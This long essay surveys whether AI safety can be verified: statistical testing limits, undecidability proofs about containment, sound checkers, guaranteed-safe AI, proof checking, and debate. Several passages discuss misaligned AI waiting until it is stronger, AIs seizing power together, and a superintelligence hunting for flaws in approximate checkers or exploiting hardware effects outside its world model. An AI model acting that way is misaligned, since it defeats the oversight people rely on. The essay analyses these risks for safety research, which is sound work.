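Engineers who can't explain a machine can still test it. If it passes *n* independent trials without failing, the 95% upper bound on its probability of failure per trial is about 3/*n*. A machine that fails with probability *p* on each trial has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of passing all *n*, and the bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. For small *p* the chance is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, and e⁻³ is about 0.05, so *np* is about 3 at the bound.

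Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urge surgeons to remember this rule when an operation has produced no disasters so far. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a death can rule out a death rate above about 1%, but not one of 0.5%. The rule is too rough for fewer than about 30 trials. For the Saturn V's 13 launches, the exact formula gives an upper bound of about 21% on the failure rate, so a perfect record was compatible with a failure rate of one in five.

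Drug companies face the same limit. *Rule of three* (2008) explains that a trial sized to show that a drug works can be too small to reveal rare harms. If none of 3,000 volunteers suffers liver failure, the true rate could still be one in 1,000, or a thousand cases among a million patients. Regulators therefore need to keep collecting reports after they approve a drug.

Aviation engineers often set a target of less than one failure per billion hours of flight. Showing that software meets this target takes about three billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 342,000 years. Even 10,000 copies of the software running day and night would take 34 years, and by then the developers would probably have changed the software.

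Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded for this reason that statistical testing cannot establish such low failure rates. They also rejected two alternatives. The first was to extrapolate from how failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs, but this too would need far too much testing. The second was to run several versions of a program, each written by a separate team. If two versions each failed once in 30,000 hours, and did so independently, both would fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. But different teams' versions may fail on the same difficult cases, and nobody could run enough tests to show that they don't. The same doubt applies to any plan for AI systems to check one another if developers trained them on similar data.

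Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, also finds that people can scientifically justify only fairly modest claims about reliability. Regulators still accept the software in airliners, largely because of how carefully developers wrote and checked it. A page from NASA's Langley Research Center concludes that developers of life-critical systems have no alternative to formal methods, which means mathematical proofs about the design. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, add that such proofs are practical only if engineers design the system to allow them. They say accurate reliability estimates also depend on the design, because the calculation becomes unmanageable if it includes too many interacting parts. Today's AI developers have not designed the billions of weights in their models in any comparable way.

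The 3/*n* rule also leaves out what people know apart from the test results. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for including that knowledge, and warns that deliberately cautious bounds can lead to worse decisions later. A driver doesn't need to test a new tyre for a million miles, because she knows how millions of similar tyres have behaved. Nobody has similar experience of superintelligence, so people bring very different expectations to the same test results.

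### Data that fit too many systems

The philosopher Marcus Arvan (2024), in *"Interpretability" and "Alignment" Are Fool's Errands*, argues that no amount of testing could show that a large language model is aligned. Any finite record of good behaviour fits a model that will always behave well, but it also fits infinitely many models that will behave well only until some later date or event, such as gaining access to a power station. Arvan says reading a model's internals has the same problem, since it also relies on a finite number of observations. He concludes that misalignment is always far more probable than alignment, whatever the evidence.

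Arvan's conclusion doesn't follow from the number of theories that fit the evidence. Infinitely many theories fit the evidence for anything people learn from experience. If a kettle has boiled safely a thousand times, its record fits infinitely many theories on which it later explodes, but nobody should be afraid of it. The number of theories also doesn't determine how probable they are. Someone could give a 99% probability to the theory that the kettle will keep working, 0.5% to one alternative, 0.25% to the next, and so on, halving each time. The infinitely many alternatives would together have a probability of just 1%.

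This reply does not fully answer Arvan's worry. We dismiss the exploding kettle because nothing in a kettle could delay the explosion until Tuesday. A system that makes plans could have a reason to wait, if it had a goal its developers would not allow and expected to be stronger later. If an aligned system and a misaligned one that is waiting would both be certain to pass a test, passing it should not change anyone's estimate of which one they have. Developers need tests on which the two would behave differently, or knowledge about which kind of system training tends to produce. Either would be evidence in the ordinary sense, so Arvan has described a difficult problem but has not proved that it is insoluble.

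### Whether there would be a second try

Yudkowsky thinks the difficulty becomes much worse when a failure could kill everyone, because any theory of how to survive an AI that can kill us has to come from experiments on AIs that can't. He compares this to testing whether you could trust someone with a billion dollars by lending them ten, which they can see isn't worth stealing.

Yudkowsky says that people won't learn enough from weaker systems, not that they will learn nothing, as critics have often taken him to mean. He compares this to NASA, which learned a great deal from earlier probes and still lost the Mars Observer. He also rejects the reply that most mistakes with AI would be harmless. A shoe company can try many designs, but its founders may get only one chance to make the company succeed. In his view, good engineers succeed partly by turning down projects far beyond them. An aerospace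 engineer would refuse to design a contagious virus that stops ageing, however careful NASA's procedures were, because nobody has a good enough theory of what such a virus would be.

*The Problem*, a MIRI essay by Bensinger, Howe and colleagues (2025), adds that many of the relevant problems don't arise in weaker systems. You can't learn how someone would use real power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching. The essay grants that a theory might one day connect behaviour in training with behaviour in the world, but people could test that theory properly only once, when a system first had a real opportunity to take over.

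Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, argues that having only one try doesn't make failure likely. Someone who sips from a new bottle of water gets only one try if the water contains a deadly poison, but poison is so unlikely that drinking is still reasonable. He also points out that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough. He is concerned about whether such practice is possible with AI.

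Carlsmith also questions whether there has to be a moment when one AI could defeat everyone. He thinks people should try to prevent such a moment by keeping power widely spread and defences strong. It would be harder to prevent a group of AIs from becoming able to take over together, since people may need some powerful AIs to restrain the others. AIs could also push humans aside without coordinating, if many of them seized power within a short time, perhaps during a war. If their attempts came months apart, people would have more time to deal with each one.

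Yudkowsky expects rival superintelligences to strike a bargain among themselves that leaves humans out, so he doesn't think they would protect us. He adds that even a clever plan for avoiding ruin could fail, and that nobody would get to try another if it did. That last point is right, but it doesn't establish how likely the plan is to fail.

In the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, the alignment researcher Sam Marks replies that people will face a critical try at each new level of capability, and that work with weaker systems can substantially reduce the risk each time. The size of that reduction matters. If there were five such steps and each carried a 10% chance of catastrophe, people would have a 59% chance of getting through them all. If they learned enough to halve the risk after each step, the chance would be 82%. Marks says that he and Yudkowsky disagree about how much such preparation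 helps, and that the essay doesn't settle the disagreement. Historical analogies can't settle it either, since some first attempts succeeded and others failed.

AI developers would need an equivalent of the boiler inspectors' cold-water test, one that puts a system under the relevant strain without the danger. Researchers can stage a false opportunity to seize power, but the test works only if the system believes the opportunity is real. A superintelligence would be much harder to fool than today's models. The single-chance argument is therefore a strong reason not to rely on trial and error at the last step, but a weaker reason to think that the earlier steps will teach us too little.

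### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend ordinary risk management in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to have their full effect because organisations adapted to them slowly. They expect people to control AI with audits, monitoring, automatic cut-outs and strict limits on what each system can access. They also doubt that anyone would put an AI in charge of something important before it had done well at less important work. A system that took instructions absurdly literally would fail at that earlier work. They want policy to concentrate on resilience, which is society's ability to absorb failures it did not foresee.

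This is a good account of how people have handled most technologies, and it would deal with many of the failures that worry AI developers. But a trial period is better at catching incompetence than dishonesty. An embezzler may do excellent work for years to get access to the accounts. Slow adoption may also offer less protection than it seems to, since a company can use its most capable system in its own laboratory long before hospitals and banks have adapted to it. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that companies should limit access and watch for deception there too. That would be ordinary security work, but the opponent might become much more capable than a human intruder.

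In *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, Venkatesh Rao goes further and calls special fears of AI philosophical nonsense. He accepts that AI could misdiagnose X-rays or cause huge trading losses, but regards these as normal engineering risks, like the collapse of a bridge. In his view, people who fear superintelligence take vague words for human traits, such as "intentionality", and imagine a "super" version of each. He thinks this could make sense only if there were something it is like to be the machine, as there is for a bat, and the machine's experience were in some way richer than ours. He argues that looking many moves ahead isn't enough, because a printed bus timetable in some sense looks a thousand moves ahead.

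Rao is right that a high score in one game doesn't establish a general power called superintelligence. But the main argument for danger doesn't depend on conscious experience. The Morris worm spread through thousands of computers, although it presumably wasn't conscious. *The Problem* defines goal-oriented behaviour as persistently changing the world in ways that produce a particular long-term result, and says that this requires no human-like desires. A chess program that nobody thinks is conscious still finds a way round its opponent's defences. Whether future systems will do the same in the wider world is a question about what they can do, whether or not they feel anything.

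### Whether safety work makes the fall worse

In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that safety measures may be dangerous. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so it is kinder to refuse and let her fall now, when she would break only a few bones.

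Their argument about AI has the same structure. They assume that a serious failure will happen, which they suggest defining as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. The more powerful the AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected result. Safety measures delay the failure while the AI becomes more powerful. Since people shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse, they shouldn't introduce the measures. Cappelen and colleagues exclude ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, because the instruments don't become more dangerous over time.

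The argument depends heavily on failure being certain. Suppose that without a safety measure an AI will fail early and kill 10,000 people, while with the measure it will fail later and kill 50,000. The measure then results in 40,000 more deaths. But if the measure also creates a 90% chance that the AI never fails, expected deaths with it fall to 5,000.

Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety would have to improve faster than danger grows, and they doubt that it can. Safety measures depend on fallible people and equipment, and preventing every disaster takes far more precision than causing damage. If safety and danger stayed roughly level, danger would eventually get ahead for a while, and the later this happened, the worse the results would be. These are reasons to expect trouble if AI keeps growing more powerful without limit, but failure is not certain, because people might stop the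 growth.

Another reply is that a bad first failure could teach people enough to prevent worse ones. The philosophers answer that their reasoning applies again to each new climb, though they admit they have no decisive argument against the hope that one bad fall would end climbing for good. They also consider a terrorist who plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. Saving the village would make the first successful attack much larger, but they agree that we should still save it if the later attacks will happen anyway. They argue that AI is different because an early disaster might make later ones less likely.

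Some safety measures also reduce the harm from a failure. Cappelen and colleagues concede that fixing handles to the rock might be a good idea, because a falling climber could grab one. Limits on an AI's access to money and computers can work like handles, since they make a takeover harder to start and reduce the damage if one begins. A technique that makes a system seem trustworthy enough to release, without reducing the harm it could do, is more like chalk, which improves a climber's grip but doesn't help in a fall.

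Boilers fit part of the argument, because better materials and valves let engineers use higher pressures, which could make a single explosion more violent. But boilers still became much safer because explosions became much rarer. Cappelen and colleagues accept a similar tradeoff for aircraft, where better maintenance may have encouraged larger planes and so deadlier crashes. They say they would worry more if a single vehicle could carry millions of people. The argument gives AI developers a reason to ask whether a safety measure will lead them to build a more powerful system than they otherwise would. If it will, they could keep the measure and agree in advance not to build the more powerful system until they have separate evidence that it is safe.

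## Proofs that no program can check every AI system

If testing can't certify a system, engineers might try to prove mathematically that it is safe. Several writers argue that this is impossible too, because no program can check every AI system. They rely on theorems about computer programs that Alan Turing published in 1936 and Henry Gordon Rice in 1953.

### Programs that may never stop

Some programs stop, such as one that adds up a shopping bill and finishes after the last item. Others run for ever, such as one that counts upwards from one until it reaches zero.

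Other programs are harder to judge. One example is a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops if it finds one that isn't the sum of two prime numbers. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that no such number exists. Computers have checked every even number up to about four billion billion without finding one, but nobody has proved the conjecture, so nobody knows whether the program would ever stop. If the conjecture is true, running the program wouldn't settle the question, even after a million years.

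The halting problem is to write a single program that can read any program and its input and always determine correctly whether that program would stop. Turing proved that nobody can write one. Suppose we had such a program, called Halts. We could then write another program, Contrary, which reads the text of a program and uses Halts to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text. If Halts outputs yes, Contrary loops forever, and if Halts outputs no, Contrary stops. When we give Contrary its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what Halts predicts. Since Halts is wrong about Contrary, no program can be right in every case.

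Rice extended this to nearly everything people might want to know about a program's behaviour. His theorem covers any property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. One such property is doubling every number the program is given. We can take any program T, with an input I, and write a new program that runs T on I, ignores the result, and then doubles our number. The new program doubles every number if T stops, but never doubles anything if T runs forever. So a checker that could always tell whether a program doubles every number would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

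Rice's theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text. For example, a checker can tell whether a program has fewer than a hundred lines by counting them.

### A program that does harm only if another one stops

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues used the same trick in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, released as a preprint in 2016 and published in a journal in 2021. They imagine a checker called Harm(R, D), which takes a program R and its input D and always correctly determines whether running R on D would harm people. A second program, Control, would run R only if Harm determined that doing so would not harm people.

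To prove that Harm cannot exist, they describe a program called HaltHarm. It takes a program T and an input I, and has two steps:

1. Run T on I, cut off from the outside world so that this step can't hurt anyone.
2. If T stops, do something that harms people.

HaltHarm harms people if and only if T stops. Running Harm on HaltHarm would therefore show whether T stops. Since this works for any T and any I, Harm would solve the halting problem. No program can do that, so Harm cannot exist.

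The paper extends this proof from programs in general to superintelligence through its Assumption 2, which states that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any program, that the state of the world it responds to can include any input for such a program, and that at least one of its possible operations harms people. Predicting whether this machine will do harm would then be as hard as making that prediction for all programs. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem.

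They use "containment" in a strict sense. A control strategy must stop the machine from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm, and must let it act the rest of the time. Locking the machine in a vault and never switching it on would not count as containment, even though it would prevent harm.

### Choosing which program to run

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge replied in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that developers don't have to deal with every possible program, because they choose which one to build. The response compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or disprove every statement, but people have proved individual theorems such as Pythagoras'.

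Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of containment with an example that also supports this reply. A "busy beaver" is a very simple machine that writes the most symbols on a blank tape before stopping, of any machine with the same number of internal states. No program can recognise busy beavers of every size. The paper reports that the best known machine with five states wrote 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps, and that nobody knew whether about 40 others would ever stop. In 2024 an online group of volunteers settled all the remaining cases and proved that the known machine was the five-state busy beaver. This is consistent with the theorem, which only rules out a single method that works for every size. The six-state case may never be settled, though, since at least one six-state machine raises a question much like a famous unsolved problem in number theory.

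Assumption 2 partly addresses the reply about choice. A laptop is one particular machine, but it will run any program its owner downloads, so no checker could always correctly determine whether opening a file on it would do harm. If a superintelligence ran whatever programs it came across, knowing exactly how it was built would not help a checker much.

But a system that can run any program won't necessarily do so. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a disciplined man with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. He could work through HaltHarm by hand, but he would need a reason to. CSER argues that developers could likewise build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. This would make a very capable AI less useful, because much of its value would come from writing and running new programs. If the developers had a suitable checker, they could let the AI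 run only the new programs that the checker approved.

Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that formal verification could prove a superintelligence safe. They say it works only for restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains, while a superintelligence would be written in a language that can express any program and would take in the state of the whole world. The point about language is weak. In 2009 an Australian team proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification, and they had written it mostly in C, a general-purpose language. Such proofs can take a lot of work, though. This one took about 20 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code. The point about the world is stronger, because whether an action harms people usually depends on facts that are not in the program.

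### A checker that may refuse

A checker can be useful without giving the right answer about every program. Suppose it spends up to an hour looking for a proof that a program will never take a harmful step, and refuses the program if it finds none. It would approve a program that adds up bills, but refuse a program that searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture and opens the gates of a dam if it finds one. If the conjecture is true, the gates will never open and the program is harmless, but the checker can't prove the conjecture. Rice's theorem implies that any checker of this kind must refuse some harmless programs, but not that it must approve any harmful ones.

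Computer scientists call a checker sound but incomplete if it never approves a harmful system but rejects some safe ones. A nightclub doorman who admits only people whose passports show they are old enough will similarly turn away some adults who left theirs at home, but a fifteen-year-old can get in only with a forged passport. A mistake in the checker's rules or its definition of harm could likewise let it approve a harmful system.

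Refusing the program with the dam would lose nothing useful. According to CSER, writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort, and engineers rarely have a reason to try. A sound checker becomes less practical as it refuses more useful programs, and how many it refuses can vary greatly even for a single checker. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a certificate that limits how much small edits to a text can change the numerical form in which an AI system stores it. The certificate is sound for every text, but the condition it needs held for 98–100% of long paragraphs and only 20–30% of short queries designed to cause trouble. A developer who insisted on this certificate would have to refuse most of these short queries.

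The journal version of Alfonseca and colleagues' paper also mentions approximate checkers, which would have a small error rate. These would be riskier to use on a superintelligence, because if it wanted to do harm, it could search for a harmful program that the checker wrongly approved, as attackers search for security flaws. A sound checker never approves a harmful program, as long as its rules are correct and its definition of harm covers everything the system might do.

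### Systems built to stop

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept that no program can check every AI. They conclude that developers should build systems that can be checked, rather than building an arbitrary system and trying to align it afterwards. They published the argument in a journal in 2025 under the bolder title *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*.

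They propose to start with a few components that have a desired property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. If you start with even numbers and only add them together, every total will be even, so you don't have to check each one. In the same way, developers could build endlessly many AI systems already proven to have the property.

Most of all, they want the system to always stop. A single pass through an ordinary neural network takes a fixed number of calculations, so it always finishes. A language model makes one pass for each token and continues until it produces an end-of-text marker. It might never produce one, so developers also set a maximum number of steps. An agent that calls the model repeatedly needs its own limit.

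If a system always stops and its input has a fixed length, a checker could in principle try every input, but in practice there are far too many. A 13-character message normally takes up 104 bits, so it has 2¹⁰⁴ possible values. A computer trying a billion per second would need about 640 trillion years. Melo and colleagues admit that this is impractical, so they suggest using a separate program, a judge, to check each output as the system produces it and replace any it rejects with a harmless default.

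Melo and colleagues illustrate this with a network that estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat. The network might produce a number such as 1.3, which isn't a probability, so a final step forces every output to lie between 0 and 1. This works even if nobody understands the network, but it relies on a definition of probability that is easy to state. If the AI designs drugs, the judge has to identify poisonous molecules, and if the AI is superintelligent, the people who write the judge may not know which ones are poisonous. Melo and colleagues say that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty, and that always stopping does not make a system aligned. For example, a program that opened the gates of a dam and then stopped would meet their requirement.

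### Finite machines and systems that rewrite themselves

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies that building finite systems that stop doesn't remove the problem. AGI means an AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a human can. The paper is a single-author preprint, and he claims considerably more in its prose than his theorems prove.

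He grants that a checker can settle the safety of one fixed, finite system by exhaustive search, though this may take impossibly long. He then uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem, which implies that no program can always tell whether a statement of logic is true in every finite structure. So no program can settle every question of the form "is this safe on all possible finite machines?" Gumbau Mezquita thinks an AGI would need such a guarantee because it could rewrite itself into any of them. This argument has the same problem as the earlier one, since developers run particular machines and could refuse unchecked changes.

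For his main result, he models these changes as a fixed rule that turns each version of a system into the next, and he assumes that the rule would make at least one safe program unsafe. He then uses Rice's theorem to prove that no program can correctly determine, for every system, whether the next change will leave its safety status the same. He concludes that people can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, and that such a system is no longer general.

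That conclusion doesn't follow. Imagine a heating program that rewrites its own timetable every night but always copies the line that limits the temperature to 25 degrees. Its behaviour never stops changing, but an engineer can prove that every version will have the limit, because the first version has it and each version passes it on to the next. The same rewriting rule might ruin some other program, and Gumbau Mezquita's theorem applies if it does, but that wouldn't affect the proof about the heating program. He says himself that the theorem may not apply if developers allow only a small, fixed set of changes. He thinks this would sacrifice some capacity for self-improvement, and he is probably right. His theorem doesn't address how much, which is an engineering question.

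He also considers the time it takes to check a new version. If the system starts work before the check finishes, it will run unchecked until then. Developers can avoid this by making the system wait, though a company in a hurry might not want to.

Another of Gumbau Mezquita's theorems concerns using a second AI to check the first, a third to check the second, and so on. He argues that a supervisor weaker than the system it checks will miss some violations, while one strong enough to catch them all will itself be a general, self-modifying AI that needs a supervisor. The last AI in the chain is therefore always uncertified, however many supervisors developers add.

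This is a serious problem for plans in which each AI vouches for another by relying on its own judgement. But his proof assumes that every supervisor modifies itself, and a supervisor doesn't have to. If the system has to supply a proof that its next action is safe, a simple program can check the proof line by line. Some working proof checkers are only a few hundred lines long, so people can read the whole program without needing another AI to supervise it. Gumbau Mezquita discusses this approach, called proof-carrying code, and notes that the system would have to give up safe actions whose proofs were too complex, because the checker is sound but incomplete. He also accepts that his results don't mean that self-modifying systems are unsafe, and that we can't use a general theorem to determine whether a particular one will fail.

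### Trying inputs and reading the program

Ideally, a checker would never approve a misaligned system, never reject an aligned one, and finish in a reasonable time. Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that no checker can do all three when alignment means behaving well on an unlimited range of inputs, but that a checker can do any two. For example, a program that approves everything is fast and never rejects an aligned system, but it is useless. Agarwal's result still allows for a fast checker that never approves a misaligned system, which is the combination that matters most for safety.

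Part of the argument rests on the limits of testing. Agarwal imagines a system that receives a number between 0 and 1 and answers "1" if the number is above some threshold. It counts as aligned if it answers "1" for at least 95% of the range, so the threshold must be no higher than 0.05. A system with a threshold of 0.04 is aligned and one with 0.06 is not, but a checker can't tell them apart unless it tries an input between those two numbers. Agarwal proves that a checker that makes *n* trials and never approves a misaligned system may have to reject aligned systems whose thresholds cover at least 1/(2(*n* + 1)) of the range. That is 5% after nine trials and 0.05% after 999.

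But a checker could read the threshold in the program. If the threshold is 0.04, the checker can conclude that the system is aligned without trying any inputs. Agarwal's definition gives the checker the system itself, but this proof assumes that it can only try inputs. Gumbau Mezquita's claim that a system can evade any checker that finishes has the same gap. He says such a checker must look at only a limited part of a system's behaviour, but someone who reads that a program multiplies whole numbers by two knows that every answer will be even, although there are infinitely many possible inputs.

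Reading billions of weights is much harder than reading a threshold, so these results do apply to a developer who can only test a model from the outside. A separate argument by Agarwal covers checkers that read the weights. For today's language models, which handle a limited amount of text with limited numerical precision, Agarwal says this argument concerns how long checking takes in the worst case, not whether it is possible.

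### From unpredictable to misaligned

Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2025) go further in *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*, arguing that full alignment is mathematically impossible for any AI general enough to run every program. They draw partly on Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that if a set of axioms is consistent, rich enough for arithmetic, and can be listed by a program, it leaves some true statements unprovable. An AI that met such a statement, they say, would have to decide what to do using rules of thumb or outside information, and its decision might be unpredictable.

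But unpredictable behaviour can still stay within limits, as with the tumble dryer and its fuse. An AI that couldn't prove whether an action was safe could ask someone or do nothing. So even if nobody can achieve full alignment, an AI won't necessarily do something terrible.

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues recommend living with misalignment by keeping many AI systems with different aims, so that they compete and none dominates. They tried this on a small scale by having chatbots debate questions such as how to stop people exploiting the natural world, with some participants trying to change the others' minds. Models with openly available weights took a wider range of positions, while the commercial models' safeguards seemed to restrict what they would say. Debates between chatbots are weak evidence of whether rival superintelligences would restrain one another.

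They also argue that the chance of all the systems turning harmful together falls exponentially with the number of systems. If ten systems each had an independent 10% chance of becoming harmful, the chance that all ten would do so would be one in ten billion, but the chance that at least one would is about 65%. Adding systems therefore helps if the good ones can reliably stop a bad one, but makes things worse if a single bad one can do irreparable damage. It also helps less if the systems tend to fail together, as separately written programs can.

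### Guarantees that rest on a model of the world

Guaranteed Safe AI, the proposal that Großmann criticises, would give an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, divides the approach into a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier produces a proof or similar assurance that the AI meets the specification, as long as the world behaves as modelled. In 2024 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funding body, committed £59 million to a programme on this approach directed by Dalrymple.

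For software that controls an insulin pump, the world model would include equations for how insulin and food change blood sugar. The specification might require the chance of dangerously low blood sugar during any night to be less than one in a million. The verifier would approve the software only if it could prove from the equations that the software meets this requirement.

None of the theorems above rules this out. The verifier may reject safe software, and the guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of a promise of no harm. The world model can also be incomplete, but *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* requires it to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and to err on the side of caution where possible. For example, the pump's designers could leave out the weather and assume that the patient might skip any meal.

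Großmann's objection that such a guarantee is only as reliable as the world model applies even to an insulin pump. Exercise can lower blood sugar for many hours. If the designers left this out of the model, the proof would still be valid, but a patient who ran a marathon could have dangerously low blood sugar that night. Engineers can correct a model of a pump because doctors have studied insulin for a century and the pump affects the patient in only one way. A superintelligence that advised a government would affect the world through what people did with its advice, and nobody has equations that describe this. If people asked the AI to write the world model for them, they would need a way to check whether it was right.

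Developers could instead restrict a superintelligence to tasks with clear specifications, such as proving theorems or writing programs that meet a stated requirement. This could be very valuable, although on Carlsmith's definition people would then have handled the alignment problem without solving it. But the computer running the system would still be part of the world. In 2014 researchers reported that a program could alter parts of a computer's memory that it had no permission to change, by reading nearby parts repeatedly and very quickly. A proof about the software would normally have depended on this being impossible. A superintelligence might discover other such effects before its designers did, and a verifier can't check for an effect that is missing from the world model.

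## How a weaker checker can verify a stronger system, and at what cost

On some tasks, a supervisor can catch every violation even if it is weaker than the system it checks, contrary to an assumption in Gumbau Mezquita's argument about chains of supervisors. This is possible because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. In 1876 the mathematician Édouard Lucas proved that 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 is not prime, using a method that didn't reveal its factors. In 1903 Frank Nelson Cole multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 on a blackboard and got Lucas's number. He reportedly said the search had taken him three years of Sundays, but anyone who can do long multiplication could check the result in a few minutes.

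### Checking a product without repeating it

In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds described a quick way to check the product of two matrices (grids of numbers). If each matrix has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, their product has 100 million entries. Computing each entry in the usual way takes 10,000 multiplications, so the whole product takes about a trillion multiplications.

Suppose a machine supplies a grid C as the product of A and B. The checker tosses a coin 10,000 times and records the results as a list *r* of zeros and ones. She multiplies B by *r*, multiplies A by the result, and then multiplies C by *r*. If C is correct, the lists from the last two steps must match. Each of the three steps takes 10⁸ multiplications, so the check takes about 3 × 10⁸.

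A small example shows how the checker can miss an error. Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the machine's answer, C, has 51 instead of 50. If the coins produce (1, 1), the checker gets (41, 93) from A and B and (41, 94) from C, so she catches the error. If they produce (1, 0), she gets (19, 43) both times and misses it. The wrong number is in the second column, so she catches it whenever the second coin produces a one.

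The check misses a wrong product at most half the time, even though several errors in the same row could cancel out. If every coin is held fixed except the one for a wrong entry's column, changing that coin from zero to one changes the row's total discrepancy, so the discrepancy can be zero for only one of the two values. Twenty independent checks would therefore all miss a wrong product with probability at most 1 in 2²⁰, less than one in a million. Together they take about 6 × 10⁹ multiplications, or 0.6% of the original work.

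This is much stronger evidence than a record of successful trials. The 3/*n* rule is useful only if future trials resemble past ones, whereas the probability here comes from the checker's own coin flips. The test works even if the machine is far cleverer than she is and tries to deceive her, as long as it can't predict the flips before it commits to an answer. She also needs to do her own arithmetic correctly, and the test doesn't check whether A and B were the right matrices to multiply.

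### Mathematics written by a machine

Mathematicians now face a harder checking task. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, covering 372 families of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Many of the results came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical arguments.

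A Lean file contains definitions, a statement and a proof. The core of Lean checks that every step of the proof follows from the axioms, the definitions or something already proved. It doesn't matter who found the proof or how. If the proof passes, the statement follows from the axioms unless the core has a bug. People have written independent checkers to guard against such bugs.

An expert still has to read the statement and the definitions behind it, because the statement may not mean what its author intended. In Lean, subtraction on the counting numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0, and dividing by zero also gives 0. A statement can also be true for an uninteresting reason. "Every prime number divisible by four is greater than a trillion" is true because there are no such primes. The expert also has to make sure that the proof adds no axioms of its own. These checks are usually far less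 work than reading the proof, but she shouldn't leave them to the system that wrote the file. When OpenAI released ten earlier results in August, the model that had found them also translated them into Lean, according to an announcement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

The manuscripts without Lean proofs are harder to trust. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of them a day after the October release. A single wrong sign had invalidated the argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*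 (2026) credits outside experts. According to Infobae, about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the proofs to be right or repairable, but he thinks some contain errors, possibly serious ones, and he is most worried about the proofs that Lean has not checked.

Formal checking also takes time. OpenAI says its model took about 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about fluid flow, and then 17 hours to formalise and verify the solution, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. People still have to decide what is worth their attention. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty of the manuscripts in his field and found seven that seemed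 relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof. Lean also doesn't check whether a result is original, and experts told Scientific American that two of the August results used earlier ideas without proper credit.

One mathematician's colleague could not understand an AI model's manuscript about one of his favourite problems. If the result had a Lean proof and he had checked the statement, he could be confident that it was true without understanding why. This is the clearest current example of people verifying work they can't follow, although the model is not a superintelligence.

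### Debate as a method of proof

Most questions can't be settled by mathematical proof. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a way to break these questions down until a person can judge what is left. Two AI systems argue for different answers, a human judge picks the winner, and developers train both systems to win.

Suppose one system reports to an auditor that a million receipts add up to £40 million, and a second system disputes the total. The first system then has to give a subtotal for each half of the pile. If the total is wrong but the subtotals add up to it, at least one subtotal is also wrong, and the second system identifies a wrong one. They keep splitting the disputed part in the same way. After twenty rounds, only a single receipt is in dispute, and the auditor can read it herself.

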